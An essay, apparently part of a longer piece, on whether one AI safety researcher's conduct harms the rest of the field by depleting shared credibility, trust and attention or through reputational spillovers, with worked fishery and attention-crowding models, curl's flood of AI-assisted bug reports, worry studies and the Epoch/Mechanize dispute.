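# Commons depletion or reputational externality: how one researcher's conduct harms the rest of the AI safety field

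## Kinds of shared goods and what it means to use one up

People who work on AI safety sometimes accuse a colleague of "burning the commons". They mean that the colleague has used up, for some private or short-term end, something everyone in the field needs, whether that is the credibility of its claims, trust among its members, or outsiders' attention. AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Its audiences are officials and legislators who might regulate AI, companies that build it, academics who review papers on it, journalists, funders and the public.

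The accusation borrows the economic idea of a commons, a resource such as a pasture or fishing ground that many people use and that too much use destroys. Whether the field should ration its public statements depends on whether credibility works the same way. If it does, every researcher who draws on it, however careful, leaves less for the rest, and rationing would make sense. But one member's conduct can harm the others (call this intra-field harm) without anybody using anything up. For example, a botched study may simply lead outsiders to think worse of similar studies. Rationing would then be a mistake, because it would silence good work along with bad. The field would do better to prevent errors or to help outsiders tell one group's work from another's.

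### Credibility, trust and attention

Credibility is an audience's estimate of how likely a claim from the field is to be right. A legislator's aide who reads that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen could, in principle, put the chance that this is true at 30 per cent, or at 80. Trust is the willingness to rely on someone, or to share information with them, without checking or enforcement. People show it in their actions, for instance when an engineer at an AI company describes an unpublished result to an outside researcher without first asking them to sign anything. Attention is the limited time, measurable in hours, that officials, reviewers, journalists and the public give to the field's claims.

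Someone can have one of the three without the others. A newspaper may give half a page to a prediction that its editor thinks absurd. The aide may consider a report almost certainly right and never read past its summary. The engineer may respect the outside researcher's judgement yet keep quiet in front of her because she talks to the press. People who complain about damage to the commons tend not to separate these goods. In 2025, for example, three researchers left the forecasting organisation Epoch for work that a critic thought would speed up AI. The critic's objections combined lost trust, harder fundraising and the speeding-up itself.

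An official who spends an hour on one briefing cannot spend that hour on another, so it is easy to explain how use depletes attention. The explanation is much harder for credibility, which is a probability that an audience assigns, because consulting a probability does not use it up. Credibility could still run down with use if an audience lowered its estimate a little every time it heard from the field, whatever it heard. But anyone who describes credibility as a depletable resource needs to explain how use depletes it.

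### The grid of goods

The vocabulary for kinds of shared goods comes from Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, two political scientists at Indiana University. Cole and McGinnis recount its history in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, a collection of the Ostroms' work. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson separated private goods from public ones, and in 1965 James Buchanan added goods that a club shares among its members. The Ostroms completed the classification in 1977, when they coined "common-pool resource" for a kind of good that had no category of its own in the earlier schemes.

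Their classification uses two attributes. Subtractability, which many economists call rivalry, is the degree to which one person's use of a good leaves less of it for others. Excludability is how feasible it is to keep people from using the good. Both vary by degree, but splitting each into low and high gives a grid with four cells.

| | High subtractability | Low subtractability |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusion easy** | Private good: a doughnut | Club good: a journal subscription |
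| **Exclusion difficult** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: a sunset |

When someone eats a doughnut, there is none left for anyone else, and the baker can refuse to hand it over without payment. A journal's publisher can also lock out people who do not subscribe, but one subscriber's reading leaves the articles intact for others. Nobody can fence off a sunset, and watching it does not dim it for other people. Fish in the open sea can be used up like the doughnut, since each fish caught leaves one fewer for other boats, but keeping boats away is expensive.

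Whatever AI safety researchers share belongs in the bottom row of the grid, because it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. No licensing board can stop a person from publishing a warning about AI and calling it safety research, and exclusion will stay hard unless the field finds a way to control who speaks in its name. People disagree about which column the field's credibility belongs in. Someone who says that a colleague has used it up implies that credibility is a common-pool resource, like the fishery. Someone who thinks that accurate work doesn't reduce the field's credibility, however much of it there is, puts credibility in the same cell as the sunset.

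The word "commons" does not settle this, because it covers more than one kind of good. Cole and McGinnis point out that people call common-pool resources, public goods and club goods all "commons", and so often mistake one for another. They add that people also confuse the kind of good with the property institutions that govern it. A fishery is the same kind of good whether it has a private owner, a village council or no rules about who may fish there. A person may therefore be right that the credibility of AI safety is a commons, in the loose sense that many people depend on it, but wrong that using it depletes it.

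A good can also move from one cell to another. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) disputes the usual scholarly view that subtractability and excludability are fixed features of the good itself, and ordinary examples support the doubt. A country club is the standard example of a club good, but its golf course becomes scarce when enough members want to play on a Saturday morning. This is congestion, a loss of value that lasts only as long as the crowding. The course is therefore a club good on Tuesday but closer to a private good at the weekend. A field whose claims reach officials twice a year may likewise belong in a different cell from one whose claims reach them every day.

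### Depletion is already an externality

An externality, or spillover, is an effect of someone's action on other people that the actor neither pays for nor is paid for. The usual example of a harmful externality is factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. An example of a helpful one is a beekeeper's bees pollinating the orchard next door.

Depleting a commons is one way of imposing an externality, so "commons depletion" and "externality" are not rival accounts of intra-field harm. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, quote an account of the standard theory of fisheries in which each fisher considers only his own costs and revenues and ignores how a bigger catch affects other fishers' returns and the future stock. That is an externality by the definition just given, and Hess and Ostrom use the same term for the harms that users of a shared resource do one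 another. Everybody in the dispute about AI safety can therefore agree that some researchers harm others. They disagree about how the harm occurs. One researcher may deplete a stock that everyone draws on, leaving less for the next user. The harm may also come from crowding, or from observers, when one member's conduct changes what they think of another. This last kind is called a reputational externality.

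### A fishery, with numbers

Harm through a shared stock is easiest to see in a fishery, which Cole and McGinnis consider perhaps the clearest example of a common-pool resource, because the fish in somebody's net are plainly separate from the fish still in the water. Hess and Ostrom make the same distinction more generally, between the resource system, which is the stock that produces a flow over time, and the resource units, which are what individual users take from it.

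Take a stock of *S* fish in water that can support at most 100. Each period the stock grows by

0.4 × *S* × (1 − *S*/100).

The stock grows slowly when there are few fish to breed, and also when the water is nearly full and food runs short. Growth peaks halfway, at *S* = 50, at 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10 fish a period. If ten users take one fish each per period at that level, they remove exactly what the stock adds, and this is the largest catch that can continue indefinitely.

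An eleventh user arrives and also takes one fish a period. The total catch is now 11 and growth is 10, so the stock falls to 49 after one period. It then falls by a little more each period, because a smaller stock grows more slowly. The stock is down to about 38.7 after ten periods and about 8.9 after twenty. In the twenty-second period, fewer than two fish are left for the eleven users. By then the newcomer has gained 21 fish, and the original ten users lose the ten fish a period that they would otherwise have caught forever.

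The eleventh user is as honest and skilled as the other ten, takes no more than they do and breaks no rule. If any one of the eleven had stayed ashore from the start, the stock would have held, so the damage comes from the total catch and can't be attributed to any one user. If the newcomer left after one period, that would not quite undo the damage. The stock of 49 would grow by 9.996 while the remaining ten users still took 10, so it would keep shrinking slowly until somebody caught less.

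In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Hardin (1968) explained why users keep coming anyway. He pictured a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal receives nearly all the proceeds, a gain of almost +1, but all the herdsmen share the cost of the extra grazing, so his own part is only a fraction of −1. If there are ten herdsmen and the extra animal does damage worth 3, its owner bears 0.3 of that and comes out about 0.7 ahead, while the other nine lose 2.7 between them. Every herdsman has the same incentive to add animals, and Hardin concluded that together they ruin the pasture.

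Later research has challenged how widely Hardin's conclusion applies. Hess and Ostrom's survey of the field, *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), lists what they regard as his mistakes. He treated a pasture with no rules as typical of all shared pastures, assumed that herdsmen hardly talk to each other and care only for their immediate interest, and saw no remedy besides private ownership and government control. Hardin narrowed the claim in a later Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, to say that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin. The correction matters for AI safety because people in the field talk to each other a great deal. Even if the field's credibility could be depleted like a stock of fish, it would not necessarily collapse. The communities from which Elinor Ostrom drew her design principles for lasting commons kept fisheries and forests going for generations.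 But the criticism concerns how people manage a subtractable good, and it remains true that whatever one person uses up is unavailable to everyone else.

### Taking something out and putting something in

Hardin's distinction between overgrazing and pollution bears more directly on research than the pasture example alone. Hardin described pollution as the tragedy of the commons in reverse, because the polluter puts something into the shared water or air, such as sewage, chemical waste or fumes, instead of taking something out. The incentive is much the same as the herdsman's, since a polluter's own share of the damage costs less than cleaning the waste before discharging it. The remedies differ because air and rivers can't readily be fenced as a pasture can. For pollution, Hardin called for laws, or taxes that make treating the waste cheaper than dumping it.

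In the fishery example, ten users take one fish each per period from a steady stock of 50. If one boat leaks fuel that halves the growth rate from 0.4 to 0.2, the stock adds only 0.2 × 50 × 0.5 = 5 fish a period, and five of the ten users would have to stay ashore to keep it at 50. The others suffer at least as much as they would from overfishing. But the harm comes from a defect in one boat, not from the number of boats, and the leak would also have halved the growth rate with a fleet of two. Repairing the leaking boat addresses the cause, which sending home a sound one does not.

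Many of the complaints people in AI safety make seem, at first sight, closer to the leak than to the eleventh boat. They object to exaggerated results, forecasts that fail in public, and breaches of confidence. They seldom object to how many sound papers a colleague publishes. If the leak is the better comparison, the phrase "burning the commons" is only half right, because somebody has damaged a commons but general restraint in using it would do very little to protect it.

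Hardin complicates this contrast, because he also held that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time, and he applied this to pollution as well as to hunting. Dumping waste on an empty frontier harms no public because none is there, but the same dumping in a city is unbearable. So the harm from pollution can depend on circumstances as much as the harm from extraction does. A failed prediction in a field that nobody follows does little harm to the other members, but the same failure in the week of a vote on AI legislation might harm them a great deal.

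Another complication is that clean water can itself run out. McKean, who writes on property rights in natural resources, lists "any environmental sink over time", meaning anything that absorbs waste, among the common-pool goods, next to forests and fisheries. If a river can break down the sewage of only ten households, an eleventh has the same effect as the eleventh boat. Audiences' tolerance for errors may be limited in a similar way. If journalists forgive one false alarm a year from AI safety and turn hostile after three, the first alarm uses up some of the forgiveness that a later one would need. Forgiveness would then be a shared stock that can run out, but a researcher who made no errors would take nothing from it.

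One of Hardin's own examples is a borderline case. He counted "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs" among the things that people put into a commons. A billboard adds something ugly to the view and also takes up space in it that nothing else can then fill. Similarly, a misleading press release about AI leaves the reader with a false belief and takes up some of the reader's time. The same document can pollute credibility and consume attention, which is another reason to examine the two goods separately.

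### A commons that use does not diminish

Commons researchers have long studied at least one shared resource, knowledge, that use generally does not deplete. In their 2007 book, Hess and Ostrom define a commons as a resource that a group shares and that is subject to social dilemmas, in which individual and joint interests conflict. They note that common-pool resources usually have high subtractability, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, as in a fishery. Most kinds of knowledge, however, have been "relatively nonsubtractive". One person's use of Einstein's theory of relativity does not reduce another's capacity to use it. Hess and Ostrom also argue that the more people share useful knowledge, the greater the common good.

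Their 2003 article separates three things that the word "information" covers. Ideas are the content, and Hess and Ostrom state that one person's use of an idea does not leave less of it for others, although somebody can exclude people from an idea by keeping it secret. Artifacts are the objects that hold ideas, such as a book, an article or a database. Readers have to take turns with a printed book, while many can read a digital file at once. Facilities, such as libraries and online repositories, store artifacts and make them available. Facilities deteriorate when nobody pays for their upkeep.

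In AI safety, a finding about how a language model behaves would be an idea, and reading about it doesn't use it up. The paper that reports the finding would be an artifact. The conferences, online archives and volunteer reviewers through which the paper reaches readers would be facilities, or parts of them, and people can crowd or neglect these. Hess and Ostrom say that knowledge faces threats too, typically enclosure (private parties fencing off what used to be free), pollution and degradation, and a failure to sustain the resource. They also recall that users of the early web complained of congestion.

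This carries over only partly to credibility and trust. Credibility depends on whether an audience believes what the field has found out, and a finding can be true, public and free to everyone while no official believes it. Reading about relativity doesn't use it up, but we can't infer from this that a ministry's confidence in AI researchers will survive a series of briefings. The work on knowledge does establish that other people's conduct can threaten a valuable shared resource even when ordinary use doesn't deplete it, so showing that a resource needs protection doesn't require showing that it is depletable.

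Management scholars have reached a similar position on the reputation of whole industries. Barnett and King argue in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an industry's shared commons cannot be physically depleted as a fishery can, but that damage to it can seriously hurt the firms that share it. In one of their examples, news of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, including those of firms with nothing wrong in their plants. Sales fell because shoppers applied what they had learned about some salad to the rest, not because the guilty firms had used up something the innocent ones needed. Barnett and King still use the word "commons", but the mechanism they describe is a reputational externality.

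### Four questions for telling the harms apart

These cases differ in ways that evidence could show, and the differences suggest four questions to ask about each of credibility, trust and attention. The answers may not be the same for all three.

*Does honest, competent use leave less for others?* This is the question of subtractability, and it separates the eleventh boat from the leaking one. Suppose that every AI safety group published only accurate, well-argued warnings, and that the number of groups doubled. If officials then believed each warning less, or had less time for each, the groups would be drawing on a common pool. If each warning fared as well as before, any harm the field suffers must come from the quality of what its members do. There is plenty of evidence about scandals and blunders, but it cannot answer this question, because a scandal would do damage in either case.

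A boat's owner can catch fewer fish or pay for a hatchery, but catching fish never leaves more of them in the sea. A shared reputation, however, can benefit from a member's conduct. Barnett and King observe that one firm's success can help to legitimise a young industry and so ease other firms' access to resources. This raises the question of *whether one member's act can also help others*. The helpful act has to be of the same kind as the harmful one. If a failed forecast lowers the standing of other forecasters and a correct one raises it, then forecasting is not a form of extraction, and a rule that discouraged all forecasts would prevent the gains as well as the losses.

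A catch reduces a stock of fish whether or not anyone can tell which boat landed it. Harm to a shared reputation depends on whether observers can tell members apart. Barnett and King hold that a reputation commons arises when one firm's conduct affects how observers judge another, and that none exists where observers can judge a firm's actions independently of its rivals' actions. One test is therefore whether the harm depends on whom observers group together. If a retracted paper hurts every laboratory when newspapers attribute it to "AI safety researchers", but hurts only its authors when newspapers name them, then the damage spreads through observers' inferences. The harm to others would then depend largely on traceability, meaning whether observers can tell which member produced a given piece of work. Observers may also group people differently from how the field defines its own membership.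 An activist whom no researcher regards as a colleague can still make the public less willing to listen to researchers, if the public takes them all for one movement.

The last question is whether the good recovers when use stops. A crowded golf course recovers within the hour. The fishery takes longer, and recovers only if some fish remain to breed. If all fishing stops at the low point of about 8.9 fish, the stock passes 50 again in the seventh period. A damaged opinion has no such growth rate. If an official concludes that the field exaggerates and then hears nothing from it for two years, she has no new reason to think better of it. She may forget, or move to another post. If she does neither, the field can change her mind only by making further claims that turn out to be right.

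## Attention as a limited resource that the field shares

Attention fits the description of a common-pool resource better than credibility or trust does, because even accurate and worthwhile papers compete for an official's hours. The classic statement of the problem is *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), by Herbert Simon, a professor of computer science and psychology. In a passage that Healthcare Economist reproduces, Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Somebody then has to divide that attention among the competing sources.

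### Ten hours a week

Suppose a legislative aide sets aside ten hours a week for briefs from outside groups. If twenty briefs arrive and she divides the time equally, each gets 30 minutes. If forty arrive, each gets 15. The first twenty groups lose half their time even if the second twenty made no mistakes and wrote briefs that are just as good.

One extra brief in a week of twenty would get about 28.6 minutes of the aide's time, taken from the other twenty at about 1.4 minutes each. The total stays at ten hours, whereas in the fishery the eleventh boat permanently reduced the total catch. The extra brief causes congestion rather than depletion, because the aide has ten hours again next week however many briefs she received this week. If half the groups then hold back, the rest return to 30 minutes at once.

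Congestion can still have lasting effects. If the legislature votes on Thursday, the ten new hours the aide has the following Monday come too late for a brief she hasn't reached by Wednesday. She can also spread her time too thinly. If a brief takes 20 minutes to understand and she gives 15 minutes to each of forty, she will understand none of them. She would do better to read thirty properly and leave ten unopened. Crowding then reduces each group's chance of being read, but not the time the aide spends on each brief she reads.

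### Why senders crowd one another

In *Information Congestion*, a model of junk mail, spam and telemarketing, Anderson and de Palma (2008) describe the recipient's attention as common property that senders overfish. Each sender decides whether a message is worth its cost, given the chance that the recipient will look at it, but ignores that sending it slightly lowers that chance for everyone else's messages.

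In the model, senders differ in how much they gain if the recipient reads their message, and those with the most to gain send first. Write *n* for the number of messages sent and *φ* for the number read. The recipient can't tell beforehand which messages are which, so she picks at random and each has a chance *φ*/*n*. New senders keep joining until, for the last of them, the expected gain only just covers the cost:

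(*φ*/*n*) × *π*(*n*) = *γ*,

where *π*(*n*) is what the last sender gains from a reading and *γ* is the cost of sending.

Suppose 100 groups might write to the aide, who reads twenty briefs a week at 30 minutes each. The gain from being read falls evenly from 100 for the group with the most to gain to zero for the group with the least, and writing a brief takes effort worth 5 on the same scale. Eighty groups will write, because the eightieth would gain 20 from a reading and has a one in four chance of getting one, so its expected gain of 5 just matches its effort. The aide's twenty readings go to groups that gain 60 on average, for a total of 1,200. Subtracting 400 for the effort of writing eighty briefs leaves the groups 800 ahead. If only the twenty groups with the most to gain had written, she would have read all their briefs, and the groups would have been 1,700 ahead (twenty readings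 worth 90 each, minus 100 for effort). Crowding destroys more than half of the possible gain, although the aide works the same ten hours in both cases. Part of the loss is the effort that went into sixty unread briefs. The rest arises because some of her readings go to groups with less to gain.

A charge for sending would help. If each brief cost its sender 20, of which 15 was a fee, fifty groups would write and the twenty readings would be worth 1,500. After 250 in real writing costs, 1,250 would remain for the groups and whoever collected the fee. Anderson and de Palma prove more generally that a small tax on messages raises the total where there is congestion. Van Zandt's *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* gives one reason to put the burden on senders, which is that they know what their messages contain, whereas receivers have to use attention to find out. If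 the extra 15 were pointless paperwork instead of a fee, however, the gain in my example would vanish, because the groups would be only 500 ahead.

These calculations count a sender's gain as a gain to society, which makes sense for a shop with something to sell but is doubtful for a lobbyist. Senders crowd one another whether or not that assumption holds, and they still do if the aide sorts her mail before reading it. In Anderson and de Palma's model, the recipient throws out whatever is plainly of no interest and picks from a "maybe" pile, and the senders in that pile crowd one another just as before.

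The content of the briefs also matters, because the recipient in the model decides how much to read based on the average benefit she expects. If every message is equally useful to her, extra senders don't change how many she reads, so they do harm only by crowding out other messages. If the latecomers' messages are less useful than the rest, they lower the average, and she reads less. If they are more useful, she reads more, which can outweigh the crowding and leave the other senders better off. Unlike a new fishing boat, which cannot increase the stock of fish, a newcomer with unusually good briefs could increase the total time the aide spends reading.

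The senders with the most to gain may not be the most useful ones, though. Anderson and de Palma compare this case to Gresham's law, the saying that bad money drives out good. Senders who gain a lot from being read will keep writing even when the chance of being read is low enough to discourage those with more to tell the recipient. In the extreme case, the recipient expects so little from her messages that she stops reading them. Anderson and de Palma cite an estimate that spam caused 16 per cent of email address changes.

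If an aide permanently stops reading messages from outside groups, the field loses the ten hours a week she spent on them, and waiting won't bring them back. Attention then behaves like a stock, made up of the people still willing to read. She could stop because of the volume alone, without losing belief in the warnings as she might after false alarms.

### How much of the crowd is the field's own

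The aide can turn briefs away, but AI safety groups can't stop others from sending them, and many will be about other subjects. Suppose ten of her forty briefs come from AI safety groups. If she spends 15 minutes on each, the field gets 150 minutes. If the groups agree to send only five, she has thirty-five briefs and can spend about 17 minutes on each. The field's total falls to about 86 minutes, and most of the time it gave up goes to other causes.

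A researcher who seeks less attention helps the rest of the field much more when the audience sets aside a fixed amount of time for AI safety. A journalist who covers only AI safety, or an aide who reserves 150 minutes for it, would give five briefs 30 minutes each. At a general machine-learning conference, however, a safety paper competes for reviewers with every other submission, including those outside AI safety. Anyone who accuses a colleague of crowding out the rest of the field therefore needs to know how the audience divides its time.

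### Reviewers and maintainers

Scientists have described peer review as a commons. Researchers read one another's papers, usually unpaid, and advise editors on whether to publish them. The phrase "reviewer commons" comes from *The tragedy of the reviewer commons* (Hochberg, Chase and colleagues, 2009), an editorial by five editors of ecology journals. They estimated that top journals rejected more than 60 per cent of submissions, and that a paper needed five to ten reviewers in total before it was published.

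Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If every journal rejects 60 per cent of submissions and authors keep trying, the average paper goes through 1/0.4 = 2.5 journals and, at two or three reviewers each time, uses 5 to 7.5 reviews. An author who tries an overambitious journal first has to wait longer, but it is the reviewers who lose the hours. Hochberg and colleagues also complained of authors who ignore the reviews and send the same manuscript elsewhere, sometimes to the same reviewers, who then become less willing to help. That complaint concerns careless use of reviewers' time, whereas the one about overambitious submissions would apply to good papers too. Their numbers are editors' estimates, not measurements.

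Whitley (2018), in *Fish stocks, grazing land, and reviewers*, objects that the commons metaphor distracts from remedies such as increasing the supply of reviewers. Authors can review papers, whereas fishing boats don't add fish. If each paper needs three reviews and brings one author who will write three, the load per person stays the same however many papers arrive. The load rises when people submit more papers each or when authors decline to review. Hochberg and colleagues noticed that some active authors were declining, and they themselves suggested recruiting more doctoral students and postdocs. Software that helps one person write several papers would increase the load further, since it adds papers without adding reviewers.

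The curl project shows how a sudden rise in machine-assisted submissions affects the people who have to read them. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainers check reports of suspected security flaws from outsiders, and they used to pay a "bug bounty" for genuine finds. Stenberg (2026), the lead developer, recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless AI-written reports became so frequent during 2025 and early 2026 that the project shut the bounty down on 1 February.

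Worthless reports were only part of the problem. They largely disappeared after curl returned in March to HackerOne, a platform for security reports. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities recovered to 15 or 16 per cent, at least the level of 2024, and more of the others identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg expected maintainers to become more overloaded.

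In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg mentioned eighteen security reports within 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier. Eight days later, in a passage from *The pressure* that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that their quality was higher than ever. He was working longer hours than he ever had, and his wife had begun to worry about it. In his email of 5 June, he said he had apologized to curl's developers because the security reports had kept him from reviewing changes that were waiting for the next release. He had also stopped giving talks until September.

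So an increase in good reports took time away from other good work, which is what subtractability means. This is only one maintainer's account, though, and most of the reports still did not describe a vulnerability. The bounty ended, the platform changed and AI tools improved at around the same time, so we can't tell from this episode which of these changed the reports, but it does show that removing the junk was not enough to relieve the readers.

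The reports were also useful. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release for 14 October that would fix twenty-two flaws, one of them serious enough for the project to schedule the release a few weeks early. Someone who takes up a scarce hour leaves less time for others but may still have made the best use of it. The same is true of an AI safety group that takes up an official's week with an urgent and correct warning. A critic who calls that misuse would have to show that what the official missed was more valuable.

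### Whether one worry drives out another

Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI often say the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If the critics are right, one part of the field is using up attention that another part needs.

Psychologists use the name "finite pool of worry" for the hypothesis that people who become more worried about one threat worry less about others. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguished it from a "finite pool of attention" and used the arrival of COVID-19 to test both hypotheses. They tracked people's reported worry and attention, along with Twitter and news coverage of several threats, in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 drew more attention and worry, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate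 change did not.

An earlier poster from the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), describes data from 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It reports that greater attention to COVID-19 was associated with less attention to terrorism but more to the economy and unemployment. A new threat may therefore draw attention away from unrelated subjects and toward those that people connect with it. A report on biased hiring software may gain or lose attention because of a warning about AI-made pathogens, depending on whether editors regard them as one story.

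Other studies of the pandemic agree more about attention to climate change than about worry. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020 and found little sign that their concern about climate change had diminished. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer climate tweets when cases and deaths were higher. The main evidence that worry fell is *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), which found that climate tweets expressed less fear and anxiety during COVID-19 surges, though this association weakened in 2021 and 2022. But people can worry about the climate without tweeting about it, so the surveys are a better guide to worry.

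Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test for AI, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

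The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. One result in the second experiment suggested distraction, as the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants in every group thought the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones.

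This is good evidence about concern, but concern isn't limited in the way attention is. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas the aide can't spend the same hour on two briefs. The surveys also made people choose by asking them to rank outcomes, but the published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. The pandemic studies suggest why the difference between concern and attention matters, since people stayed worried about the climate even while attention to it fell.

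*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction simply distract individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A survey of the public can't settle whether this happens. Comparing committee agendas and officials' meeting diaries from before and after a wave of extinction warnings would come much closer.

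## Trust among researchers and whether use spends it

In April 2025, three researchers who had left the forecasting organisation Epoch announced a company that would try to automate all human work. One critic called this a massive burning of the commons. He meant chiefly the trust that lets people in AI safety talk openly to forecasters, not the field's credibility with outsiders. Others in the field doubted that the three had damaged any such commons.

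### The departures from Epoch

Mechanize's founders said openly that they wanted to speed AI up. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) described simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI systems could learn everything people do in their jobs. They estimated the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year, predicted "vast abundance" from full automation, and wanted it as soon as possible. The Decoder reported in *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* that their first target was software development.

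Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that Besiroglu and Erdil would stay for another month or so. Besiroglu had been Epoch's associate director since its launch. Epoch publicly wished the three founders luck, but Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable AI. The founders' announcement doesn't mention Epoch, so it isn't evidence either way. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) reported concern that the startup would tarnish Epoch's reputation.

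The phrase about the commons comes from *Chris Leong's Quick takes* (Leong, 2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after the announcement. Leong wrote that forecasting groups need staff with a range of views, to counter bias, and outsiders who will talk to them freely. Hiring such staff and talking freely to the groups both become risky, he argued, if staff who worry less about AI then use what they learned to profit from speeding it up. He also expected Epoch to have more trouble raising money, even though he thought its work was very good, and concluded that such groups should be more careful about whom they hire.

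An Epoch employee replied that this would lead to an intellectual bubble, and that AI safety would suffer if it relied only on forecasts from its own advocates. Leong agreed that screening has drawbacks. He wanted people to listen to the best forecasters whatever their opinions, but thought that funders and employers could still ask what a forecaster might do next. Another commenter wondered what "diversity of viewpoints" could mean if nobody on the staff may ever do something the others consider harmful. That is a good argument against hiring only people who are certain never to do such a thing. Leong didn't propose that, but even mild screening will turn away some of the people whose disagreement makes a forecasting group useful.

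Another objection was that nobody had shown that the founders broke a promise. The commenter who raised it contrasted a doctor's duty to keep a patient's records private with a general rule that you must not use what people tell you against their interests. That rule would also apply to the employees who left OpenAI over safety concerns and then criticised it. OpenAI's staff may have become more guarded afterwards, yet few people in AI safety would say that those critics misused what they knew. Leong answered that people need to speak freely to forecasters somewhat as they do to doctors and lawyers, whose professions have rules about such information, though he admitted the analogy was imperfect.

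When the same commenter asked what the misuse had been, Leong said that, in his view, the founders were recklessly accelerating AI. The commenter replied that Leong should have said so at the start, without the talk of commons and trust. The commenter seems largely right. If the three had left to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, using the same knowledge, hardly anyone who had confided in Epoch would have felt betrayed. And if speeding up AI is reckless, it would be just as reckless for founders who had never worked at Epoch.

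Part of the complaint about trust holds despite this objection. An engineer who fears faster AI may tell forecasters less, whether or not anyone broke a promise, and the forecasters who stayed at Epoch would lose information through no fault of their own. Leong predicts this harm in the post but gives no example of anyone who stopped sharing information.

How much the announcement should have changed someone's mind also depends on what they believed before. The founders had argued in public, including on long podcasts, that the usual case for AI risk was weak, so people who had followed them learned little from the announcement. Others had thought Epoch was a safety organisation. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote during the dispute that his staff held a range of views and that he had become more sceptical of AI risk. One commenter asked whether donors who had paid for several years of work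 in advance would have done so if they had foreseen this change, but acknowledged that the donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for.

### A resource that grows with use

The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to doubt that use depletes trust the way fishing depletes a fish stock. In *Against Parsimony* (1984), he disputed Dennis Robertson's argument, made thirty years earlier, that economists help society economise on love by finding arrangements that work even when people are selfish. Economising on love makes sense if use depletes it, but Hirschman thought that love, benevolence and civic spirit were more like a skill such as playing the piano, which improves with practice and fades without it.

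Trust often grows with use. Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells an outside researcher about an unpublished result, and the researcher keeps it to herself. The engineer now has some evidence that she is discreet, and will probably tell her more next time. If he had kept quiet to save his trust for later, he would not have that evidence.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in *Trust* (1988, electronic edition 2000), a collection he edited, that trusting people can produce the behaviour that seems to be trust's precondition (quoted in Allegra Lab's *Trust a pragmatics of social life*). The researcher may keep quiet partly because she knows the engineer is relying on her. In the same collection, the economist Dasgupta's *Trust as a Commodity* treats a reputation as a capital asset that people invest in. A researcher who passes up an easy headline to protect a source is making that kind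 of investment, and she expects a return in later conversations.

Hirschman added, however, that these resources also become scarce when people rely on them too much. This seems to describe someone who repeatedly asks for trust without ever showing that she deserved it. The researcher might ask the engineer for another unpublished result every month, promising each time to use it well but never showing him what came of the last one. By the fourth request he would be reluctant, as if each earlier one had used up some of his trust.

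Some arithmetic suggests another explanation. Suppose the engineer starts out 90 per cent sure that she is reliable. He thinks a reliable researcher would have something to show him before the next request 80 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one 40 per cent of the time. Silence is then three times as likely from an unreliable researcher (60 per cent against 20), so each silent month cuts the odds that she is reliable to a third of what they were. After three silent months, the odds have fallen from 9 to 1 to 1 to 3, and his confidence from 90 per cent to 25.

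If the work were so secret that even a reliable researcher could show him nothing, her silence would not count against her, and he would still be 90 per cent sure she was reliable after a hundred requests. So his trust falls because the proof is missing, and she can reverse the decline by showing him good work, which doubles the odds that she is reliable each time.

This doesn't cover everything people mean when they say someone has used up their trust. Each disclosure may take an hour of the engineer's time and carry some risk of trouble with his employer, and he can tire of doing favours even for a person he trusts completely. His time and patience are limited, so if ten researchers all want favours, they crowd one another, however reliable they are, just as the groups writing to the legislative aide do.

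### Spending trust and staking it

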